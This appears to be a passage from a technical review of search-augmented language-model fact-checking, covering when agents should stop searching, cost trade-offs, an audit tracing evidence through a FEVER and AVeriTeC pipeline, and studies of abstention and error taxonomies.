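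The team tuned FIRE on 631 claims from Factcheck-Bench, then tested it on 559 claims from three other datasets: FacTool-QA (233), FELM-WK (184) and BingCheck (142). Most of the claims come from answers written by language models, and each is labelled true or false. The table gives macro F1, calculated from the published scores for the two labels, and the total cost and time for the 559 claims.

| System and model | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Model cost | Search cost | Hours |
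|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.6 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.3 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | $1.70 | none | 1.0 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.74 | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.3 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.3 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 | $0.11 | none | 1.3 |

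With GPT-4o mini, FIRE cost about a tenth as much as SAFE. Its model costs were a third of SAFE's, and its search costs were a fifteenth. Xie and colleagues report larger savings, 7.6 times on the model and 16.5 times on searches, but those figures are averages across SAFE and other systems, two of which had much higher model costs. With GPT-4o, FIRE cost a little under half as much as SAFE.

FIRE and SAFE were about equally accurate, but the comparison is a weak test of a stopping rule. On FELM-WK and BingCheck, GPT-4o did at least as well without any search, so a rule that never searched would have looked good. Search clearly helped on FacTool-QA, where SAFE scored higher than FIRE with both models. That lead is uncertain, because when Cao, He and colleagues (2026) reran both systems with GPT-4o in *MERMAID*, FIRE scored 0.77 and SAFE 0.76.

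The team also dropped the claims in BingCheck and Factcheck-Bench that annotators had labelled "not supported". Those claims would have tested whether an agent stops searching and abstains when it should. FIRE can't abstain because it must answer true or false.

A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to what it knows. With searches priced at about a tenth of a cent each, GPT-4o averaged one search per claim and GPT-4o mini only a third of one, although the smaller model presumably knows less. On BingCheck, GPT-4o mini judged most claims without searching when it wrote out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when prompted not to write it out. Writing out the reasoning can't have given the model new facts, so it apparently just made the model more confident.

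The team compared nine models from 2023 and 2024 on Factcheck-Bench. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with an F1 of 0.88 on true claims and 0.69 on false ones, but GPT-4o mini was close behind at 0.87 and 0.67. The model calls cost $145.66 for o1-preview and $0.19 for GPT-4o mini, or 766 times as much for o1-preview. With search costs included, o1-preview was about 230 times as expensive. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, did worse than GPT-4o mini and cost more, partly because they searched more often.

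### Repeated queries and forced searches

The models in FIRE often repeated a query in slightly different words, even when prompted to seek new information. The researchers tried using a small embedding model to compare consecutive queries and results, ending the search when two in a row were nearly the same. With GPT-4o mini on Factcheck-Bench, this cut the search cost from $0.44 to $0.29 without hurting accuracy. Prompting for more varied queries didn't help. A repeated query is therefore a useful sign that the agent has no new searches to try.

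The team also tried to correct overconfidence by requiring at least one search, or at least two, before a verdict.

| Rule, GPT-4o mini on Factcheck-Bench | Search cost | True claims recognised | False claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only when unsure | $0.44 | 84% | 74% |
| At least one search | $0.83 | 81% | 78% |
| At least two searches | $0.87 | 79% | 77% |

Requiring one search led the model to catch about six more false claims but reject about 14 more true ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra results added noise. The model may also have judged true claims more strictly once it had text to compare them with. Their error analysis includes a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" that the model rejected because the name appeared in the evidence as "Word-Cross Puzzle".

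The figures for two searches are less informative. Two searches for each of 631 claims should have cost at least $1.33, so the model apparently made fewer than two for many of them.

### Over-search and under-search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured unnecessary and missing searches at each step of a trajectory. A step where the model searched counts as over-search if the model can answer the same sub-question from memory and the earlier context. A step where the model relied on memory counts as under-search if the information in it is wrong.

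over-search rate = unnecessary search steps ÷ all search steps

under-search rate = wrong steps without a search ÷ all steps without a search

The test used two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to search, and four sets of questions that each require several facts.

| Model | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
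| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34% |

The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of the steps it took without searching. Some of those errors may have been faulty reasoning that no search would have fixed, so the 63% probably overstates how often it should have searched. The over-search rate also counts some searches that a fact-checker would want, because even when a model remembers a fact correctly, a search can supply a source that a reader can check.

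The team's remedy changes the training reward. Normally the model earns a reward whenever its final answer is right. Under the new rule, if the model searched, it must also have been confident in its queries, which the team measures by the probability of their least likely token. This reduced missing searches much more than unnecessary ones. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had an under-search rate of 34.7%, compared with 42.0% under the ordinary reward, and an over-search rate of 19.9%, compared with 21.1%. Its average accuracy on seven question sets was 34.4% instead of 30.9%.

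Rewarding a model only for avoiding unnecessary searches can make it skip necessary ones more often. In *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, such a reward lowered the over-search rate from 6.1% to 4.9% but raised the under-search rate from 47.5% to 52.7%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a different detection method.

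Stopping too early seems to be common among trained search agents. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduced SeekBench, a test of how agents gather and use evidence, and applied it to 28,493 trajectories. According to *DoGBench* (2026), the SeekBench results showed that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the trajectories. Some of those answers may still have been right, since the models could fill gaps from memory.

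### Checking the evidence instead of the confidence

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a separate model to decide whether to search again. Before the search begins, a model lists the facts the answer requires. For the invented claim about Acme, the list would be the company's founder, the town where the founder was born and the country that town is in. After each search, a small trained checker compares the new sentences with every fact on the list. The search stops when every fact has a match.

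Roh and Han first tested the checker on a 3-billion-parameter agent that rarely stopped by itself. The agent used all eight of its allowed search rounds on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. The checker cut the number of rounds by 17% and 18% on two datasets and by 2% on a third, with no significant loss of accuracy. When Roh and Han built the lists from the reference evidence, the savings rose to between 20% and 45%, so poor lists account for much of the difference.

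A 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem. On 51% to 79% of questions, it stopped searching before it had matched every fact on the lists built from the reference evidence. Making it continue in those cases raised overall accuracy by about 3 to 8 points. On the HotpotQA questions where it had stopped early, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from searching longer rather than from stopping at the right moment.

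The checker processes more text than it saves, about 5,000 to 8,500 extra tokens per question. Using it still saves time overall because it can score many sentences at once, while the agent writes one word at a time. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the time per question fell by 14%.

In the main experiments, the collection was also guaranteed to contain the evidence. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, the checker found a full set of matches on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, so the agent still needed another way to stop. Fact verification is harder still because a false claim may have no supporting evidence. If the list for *Reign Over Me* contained "the film dates from 2010", nothing would match it. The item should ask for the film's release year, so that evidence against the claim can also complete the list.

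Learned stopping rules vary in how well they carry over to new material. Roh and Han trained a classifier on three datasets to decide when to stop searching, but it almost never stopped the search. When trained on one dataset, it cut search rounds on that dataset by 21% but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. ProClaim's small stopping network carried over to new scientific claims, though Ai and colleagues found that it let the agent run for more rounds than a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

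### How many searches are enough

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, varied only the maximum number of searches. They tested six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o4-mini, on about 500 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA questions often need one document, while those in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA need several. The prompt showed how many searches and tokens the model had left. Each search returned five passages. The program removed the search tool after the last permitted search.

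The table averages the published accuracy of the six models.

| Maximum searches | TriviaQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2 | 56.1 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 28.5 |
| No limit | 76.6 | 74.9 | 34.4 |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches. This is true of HotpotQA, but removing the three-search limit added 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 5.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains varied widely between models. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek V3 rose from 71% to 86%, while Qwen 3 14B didn't improve. The study tested nothing between three searches and no limit, so four or five searches might have produced the same gains.

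The low scores with one search may also make the second and third searches look more useful than they are. Gemma 3 27B answered only 33% of the trivia questions with one search and 75% with no limit, a surprisingly large gap for questions that often need a single document. McCleary and Ghawaly suggest that models with only one search used up their token allowance on long responses. Three searches is a reasonable starting point for checking claims, but it needs testing on them because the study used questions with short answers.

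More searching can also make a model less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. As they raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 rounds of searching, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven rounds, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. In a fact-checking system, this could turn correct verdicts of "not enough information" into wrong ones.

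### Why long searches fail

Long searches often end in wrong answers, partly because hard questions take longer. But agents also differ a lot on the same questions, both in accuracy and in how much they search. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same search tool and 830 difficult questions. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33.

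In successful runs, agents usually found their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards. In unsuccessful runs, they found some or none of it, then continued for much longer without finding the rest. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an agent cut off after finding its first key document would still answer correctly.

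Each search also adds text to the context, which eventually fills up. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the six agents, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context was full. Performance can suffer much earlier. Cao and colleagues limited their fact-checking agent to five steps, but Llama models still called the same tools repeatedly. The results accumulated in the context, and the models gave wrong verdicts even when they had found the right evidence.

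Failed searches in the context also seem to make a model give up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often gave no answer, or a wrong one with low confidence, long before the context was full. This happened even on questions the same model usually got right. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs this way on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Prompting it to keep searching, up to twice per run, lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

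Removing old search results worked better. GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed document collection, rose from 65.6% to 80.2% when it kept only the results from its latest three turns. The agent also made almost twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain came from extra searching.

A fact-checking agent needs to keep the evidence it removes from its context, since the verdict may depend on it. Cao and colleagues store evidence outside the context and reuse it for later claims about the same people, places or events. With GPT-5 mini, this cut tool calls by 48.5% across five datasets and raised macro F1 on all of them. The reduction in tool calls would be smaller for unrelated claims.

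### When extra calls pay for themselves

Suppose a builder has 1,000 claims and can use one, three or nine model calls for each. One call gives a verdict from memory. Three calls allow two searches and a verdict, and nine allow eight searches and a verdict. Assume that:

- the first prompt has 500 tokens, and each search adds 2,000 tokens that the model rereads on every later call
- each call produces 200 tokens
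- a million tokens cost $2 to read and $10 to write, and a search costs $0.001

With n calls, the model reads 500n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens per claim. The second term grows with the square of n because the model rereads everything from the earlier calls on each new call.

| Calls per claim | Tokens read per claim | Reading | Writing | Searches | Total for 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $1 | $2 | $0 | $3 |
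| 3 | 7,500 | $15 | $6 | $2 | $23 |
| 9 | 76,500 | $153 | $18 | $8 | $179 |

Nine calls cost almost 60 times as much as one. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already read, the cost of nine calls falls to about $71.

Whether the extra calls are worth it depends on what a wrong verdict costs. If correcting an error costs $1, going from one call to three must fix at least 20 more verdicts per 1,000 than it spoils, a gain of 2 percentage points. Going from three to nine costs another $156 and needs a gain of 15.6 points. If each error takes half an hour of a journalist's time, worth $20, the required gains are only 0.1 and 0.8 points.

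In McCleary and Ghawaly's experiment, removing the three-search limit added at most six points on average. A gain of that size would easily justify the cost of nine calls if each error costs $20, but not if each costs $1. The builder should measure the gain on the claims the system will actually check. Detecting an improvement as small as 0.8 points takes more than 6,000 labelled claims if the three-call and nine-call versions differ in correctness on a tenth of them.

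## Telling search errors from judgement errors

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Pavlíček and colleagues gave it to a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The search found the sentence that FEVER's annotators had marked, according to which the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A program that checks each verdict against the evidence found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

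The final answer was wrong, and more searching would not have corrected it. But in an accuracy score, this run looks the same as one in which the search found nothing. The November 2026 audit traces the reference evidence for 293 claims through the system to find where evidence gets lost and what happens to the evidence that reaches the judge.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

The system works in four stages:

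- Retrieval returns candidate passages for a query.
- Search control writes the queries and decides whether to search again.
- Selection picks the passages that the judge will read.
- Judgement produces a verdict, which a program then checks against validation rules. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information".

The selection step can also lose evidence. After each search, it ranks all the candidate passages against the original claim again, so a new passage can push out one that the judge needed.

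FEVER lists one or more sets of sentences for each supported or refuted claim, and any one of these sets is enough to settle it. Let 𝒜ᵢ be the sets for claim i, and let Pᵢ be the annotated sentences present at some stage of the system. Complete recovery is then

Cᵢ = 1 if A ⊆ Pᵢ for at least one set A in 𝒜ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

If only one of the two sentences needed for the claim about the Rodney King riots reaches the judge, C is 0. Evidence recovery is the average of C over all claims. It does not count passages that the annotators never marked, even ones that would settle the claim equally well.

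The team took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC, and checked each claim against a small collection and a full one. The small collection contains only annotated evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and the annotators' questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search of it succeeds, so most of the remaining errors must come from later stages. The full collection is all 5.4 million pages of Wikipedia for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC.

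### When the evidence is easy to find

With the small collections, a single hybrid search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that have any. The team compared it with four more elaborate search controls. In the "gate", the model reads the selected passages and can trigger more searches, up to three in total. In the "ledger", the model writes up to three questions, searches for each and follows up on any still unanswered. The "dependency controller" puts the answer to one question into the next query, as the claim about Acme's founder requires. The tool agent is a full search agent that leaves the verdict to the judge.

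| Search control, small collections | FEVER accuracy (%) | FEVER 2.0 accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC accuracy (%) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | 81.0 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

None of the four beat a single search, unsurprisingly, since there was almost nothing left to find. The gate and the ledger did slightly worse, but this doesn't show that they do harm. Together they changed whether 22 verdicts were correct, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received exactly the same text as after a single search. Those 21 verdicts differed only because the model's answers vary between runs.

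The dependency controller was clearly worse. Some part of the procedure failed in 58 of its 293 runs, often because the model's plan or an intermediate answer was invalid. Pavlíček and colleagues count these runs as errors even when the judge still gave a verdict, so the scoring explains part of the gap.

With one search, the system got 78 claims wrong. Sixteen were Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", which have no reference evidence to trace. Of the other 62 errors, four were failed runs and two came after a selection step dropped part of the evidence. In the remaining 56, the judge gave the wrong verdict despite having the complete evidence.

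In 33 of these 56 errors, the system abstained, answering "not enough information" on a claim that the annotators had found to be supported or refuted. The 12 errors on the two Wikipedia datasets that weren't abstentions must have been reversals, where the system answered "supported" for a refuted claim or the other way round.

### Abstentions from the judge and from the rules

The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33 claims. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which the program overturned. Ten of the overturned verdicts were correct and eight were wrong.

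Many of the judge's own abstentions look defensible. In one case, the evidence gave the genre of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the judge declined to conclude from this that the film isn't horror. A film can be both, and FEVER's instructions rule out a similar inference for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, but the reference label for the film claim is "refuted". The judge also had a passage that defines benzodiazepines as drugs, and it declined to conclude that no music genre is called benzodiazepine.

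On AVeriTeC, four of the judge's abstentions were on claims from satirical or fabricated news. The judge had evidence of the origin, but its stated reason for abstaining was that the passages didn't discuss the event itself. A journalist would normally treat the satirical origin as enough. Four other abstentions were on claims that needed a calculation or an evaluation, such as working out a percentage from two counts. A clearer instruction about which inferences are allowed might fix many of these cases, but another search probably wouldn't. Claude proposed these groupings from the saved replies and nobody has independently checked them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the recorded verdicts.

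The program applies four validation rules. Stance alignment requires at least one passage that the judge marked as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a "supported" verdict, the coverage rule requires the judge to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim. Under the conflict rule, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, the judge marked passages on both sides. For claims with a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", attribution review uses another model call to check who said what and when.

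| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict rule | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The coverage rule overturned no verdicts here. Attribution review caused most of the harm, partly because its trigger was crude. One claim said that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria, and the program mistook "states" for a reporting verb. Another said that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The judge refuted it with a passage saying there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the review rejected the refutation.

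The rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, gained one correct verdict on FEVER, and made no net difference on FEVER 2.0. The loss on AVeriTeC doesn't justify dropping them, since a reader has little use for a verdict that no passage supports. But a rule that can only abstain discards the information in the passage markings. In all five cases like the Labor Day claim, where the judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict, taking the verdict from those markings would have given the right answer.

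### Ten judges with the same evidence

The team gave ten judges identical passages from the small collections to find out whether these problems were peculiar to one small model. This experiment came before the main comparison and used an earlier prompt and no attribution review, so its figures don't match the ones above. The table gives totals across the three datasets. Its abstention column counts supported and refuted claims whose final label was "not enough information", whether the judge or a rule assigned it.

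| Judge | Correct verdicts (of 293) | Abstentions (of 215) | Abstentions due to a rule | Net effect of the rules on correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 224 | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 221 | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 219 | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 218 | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 214 | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 202 | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 202 | 75 | 21 | −15 |
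| DeepSeek R1 32B | 198 | 40 | 8 | −5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 196 | 60 | 5 | +3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 181 | 82 | 3 | 0 |

Every judge abstained on some claims that the annotators had decided, and larger models didn't reliably abstain less. The 9B model abstained least, but the team had used these claims while developing the system, which may have favoured that model. For the other nine judges, most abstentions came from the judge itself.

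The abstentions also clustered, with at least seven of the ten judges abstaining on each of 26 claims and none abstaining on 76 others. The judges may share a stricter standard of proof than the annotators, or the evidence for the 26 claims may have been weak. The team didn't trace the reference evidence in this experiment, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

Eight of the ten judges made the Labor Day error. The rules flagged 27 replies in which the verdict contradicted all of the judge's confident passage markings. In 19 of these, the markings agreed with the reference label. A system can easily check for this contradiction and ask the judge to answer again.

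The rules hurt seven judges, helped two and made no net difference for one. Muse Glimmer lost 15 correct verdicts, mostly because it tended to report low coverage when it called a claim supported. A rule that works with one model may therefore need retesting when a developer switches to another.

### When the evidence is hard to find

The accuracy of a single hybrid search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC when it used the full collections. The team left out the dependency controller, whose failures a larger collection couldn't fix.

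| Search control, full collections | FEVER accuracy (%) | FEVER 2.0 accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC accuracy (%) | Complete evidence reached the judge, FEVER (of 66) | Same, FEVER 2.0 (of 62) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 54 | 55 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 54 | 56 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 55 | 57 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 43 | 42 | 7.7–10.9 |

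There was now evidence for a second search to find, but the gate and the ledger seldom found it. The tool agent delivered complete evidence less often than a single search, despite making eight to eleven times as many model calls. It found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that have any, but left some of it out of its final selection, so the judge received complete evidence for only 85 claims. The single search delivered complete evidence for 109.

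Even so, the agent scored four points higher than the single search on FEVER, six points higher on AVeriTeC, and five points lower on FEVER 2.0. All three differences are within the margin of error. On FEVER and AVeriTeC, much of the agent's advantage came from claims labelled "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", rather than from claims that needed evidence.

The team repeated the comparison on 714 Wikipedia claims that it hadn't used before. The single search got 398 right and the agent 387, which puts the agent 1.5 percentage points lower (95% interval: 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher). A gain of more than about two points is therefore unlikely for this agent on this kind of claim. The agent again did better on the 238 claims labelled "not enough information", getting 90 right against 67 for the single search, but worse on the other 476, getting 297 right against 331.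 It delivered complete evidence for 233 claims, compared with 309 for the single search.

### Why the Wikipedia loss fell on "not enough information"

Missing evidence doesn't seem to explain the lower Wikipedia scores. Although 18 fewer claims reached the judge with a complete set of evidence when the search used Wikipedia, the single search led to 101 correct verdicts with either collection on claims that have reference evidence. The same facts may have appeared in sentences that the annotators hadn't marked, or the judge may have learned them in training.

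The entire drop in accuracy was on the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right with the small collections and 14 with the full ones.

For 39 of these claims, the small collections contained nothing about the subject, so abstaining was easy and the system was right on 38. For the other 26, the collections contained sentences annotated for a related claim, and the system was right on only 11. All of Wikipedia contains plenty of text about nearly any subject in FEVER, and when the judge had that text to read, it usually ruled the claim "supported" or "refuted". Those verdicts accounted for 48 of its 51 errors on the 65 claims, and the other three were failed runs.

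The high scores on the small collections therefore overstated how well the judge could recognise insufficient evidence. Some of the new verdicts might be right, because the annotators could have missed a relevant page. Nobody has checked whether the retrieved text justified these verdicts.

On AVeriTeC, the loss was mainly on refuted claims, where correct verdicts fell from 42 to 20 out of 66. The table sorts the single search's errors by the point where the reference evidence went missing. It covers all three datasets but leaves out the Wikipedia claims with no reference evidence.

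| Where the evidence was | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but dropped by selection | 2 | 3 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Failed run | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the full collections, the judge had far fewer chances to get a claim wrong when it had all the evidence, so the fall from 56 to 20 doesn't mean that it got better. Most of the 56 were AVeriTeC claims, and with the full collections only six AVeriTeC claims reached the judge with every page the annotators had cited.

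Missing pages don't fully explain the drop either. On the 39 claims for which the archive had every cited page, correct verdicts halved from 26 to 13. The search rarely returned those pages, and when it did, the judge worked from raw page text instead of an annotator's tidy answer. A similar mix of causes may explain the gap between searched and reference evidence that Usmanova and colleagues found in August 2026.

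### How far the audit generalises

The result about extra searching depends heavily on the agent. In the audit, all the searches were controlled by one 9B model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and small models are often poor at planning searches. Further searches did help in Ai and colleagues' test on scientific claims, where a much stronger model chose the queries. The audit is good evidence that more searching can fail to help, but a current commercial agent might not fail in the same way.

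The team also used all 293 claims during development and read errors on some of them while writing earlier rules. It switched those rules off for the audit, but the scores still don't measure performance on new claims. The 714 further claims avoid this problem, but they cover only Wikipedia and were used only to compare the agent with a single search.

For AVeriTeC, complete recovery means different things in the small and full collections. In the small collections, it means that all the annotators' questions and answers reached the judge, which happened for 99 of 100 claims. In the full collections, it means that at least one passage from every cited page reached the judge, and that passage could come from the wrong part of the page. The fall from 99 to 6 is partly due to this difference in measurement.

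Repeating a run also changed verdicts, though the team had set the model to give the same answer each time. When the team ran the single search twice on the full collections, the judge received identical text for 292 of 293 claims, but 32 verdicts changed. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66% on FEVER and fell from 57% to 52% on FEVER 2.0. The agent's leads and deficits are about as large as these changes. The server's reuse of stored text from earlier requests may be the cause, but the team didn't test this.

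Answers were steadier in a further run in which the server kept one copy of the model loaded throughout. In that run, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, so briefly checking whether the evidence is sufficient may help slightly. The agent corrected 34 verdicts and made 24 correct ones wrong, a difference still too small to show whether it helps. With a hundred claims per dataset, a benefit of a few points could easily go undetected.

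### Do models know when the evidence is enough?

Evidence recovery depends on what annotators happened to mark. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that doesn't need reference evidence. A text is sufficient context for a question if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

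Under this definition, a text with a definite but false answer counts as sufficient, so the measure can't replace a check of whether the source is right. Its advantage is that a model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues used these labels to sort the answers of several 2024 models. The larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often erred or abstained even with sufficient context. The 9B judge in the audit both abstained on claims with complete evidence and gave verdicts on claims without enough.

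Retrieved text can make a model less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text answered many of the questions. But models also gave wrong answers to many questions that the text didn't answer.

*CLADE* (2026) tested something closer to what happened on Wikipedia by comparing pages that don't mention the answer with pages that give only its broad category. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained much less with the category pages, and many of the extra answers were wrong. The questions with category pages were also harder, which explains part of the difference. After adjusting for difficulty, pages that don't mention the answer raised abstention by 28.5 points over answering from memory, and category pages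 raised it by 14.7. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page after the adjustment. The effect is still a plausible reason why the judge in the audit gave verdicts when shown related pages.

An answer given without enough evidence can still be right. The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. When *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withholds the evidence from a model, it therefore doesn't automatically count the model's verdict as an error.

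In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary details. Some models recognised in their reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. Similarly, the judge reasoned correctly about Labor Day and then entered the wrong verdict.

Instructions and wording also affect abstention. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that explicitly telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), inserting an earlier, confident answer into the conversation lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points on the same neutral evidence. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, although some of those replies may only have meant that it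 couldn't confirm the claim. An abstention rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

Joren and colleagues combined the model's stated confidence with a separate model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient. Abstaining when the combined score was low raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percentage points in the best cases, though on some datasets the sufficiency judgement did not help.

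### Why error taxonomies disagree

In their 2022 error table for ReAct, Yao and colleagues put bad search plans and misread evidence in the same category. Newer studies of search agents separate the two but differ on which is the bigger problem. The agents in these studies answer hard research questions, often over dozens of steps, and none of the studies tests fact verification directly.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 trajectories from agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each trajectory into stretches of work with one aim, such as searching or comparing candidates, and experts marked the stretches that contained harmful errors. Only 2.9% of the search stretches contained such errors, compared with 60.5% of the stretches where the agent settled on an answer and 51.8% of those where it wrote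 the answer up.

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare the failed runs of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human solutions, and recorded 555 separate errors. The largest category was errors in finding sources, ahead of reasoning. Consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches were among the most common.

Much of this disagreement comes from what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues count a failed search only if the agent then relies on it. If an agent never finds the right page and then guesses, they count the guess as an error, whereas Wan and colleagues would also count the missing source. The 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that search works 97% of the time.

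In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an early judgement error led to poor searches. An agent had to identify a snooker match from details about its players, breaks and referee. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the details, and spent its later searches trying to confirm that choice. At one point it used the winner's first year as a professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Counting the later searches as separate search errors would hide the judgement error that caused them.

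The share of failures caused by search errors also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled each failed run by the earliest point at which it became unrecoverable. Following a bad search direction early on caused about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, but about 6% on GAIA, a set of questions that need several steps and tools. On GAIA, more failures came from putting the answer together. Most claims name their subject, so fact-checking failures may be closer to those on GAIA, but nobody seems to have measured this.

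Models also fail differently on the same questions. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B the same two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. The table totals the paper's error labels across about 400 questions from four sets.

| Error | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5 mini |
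|---|---|---|
| Ineffective query | 79 | 67 |
| Ignored evidence it had found | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on snippets | 34 | 38 |
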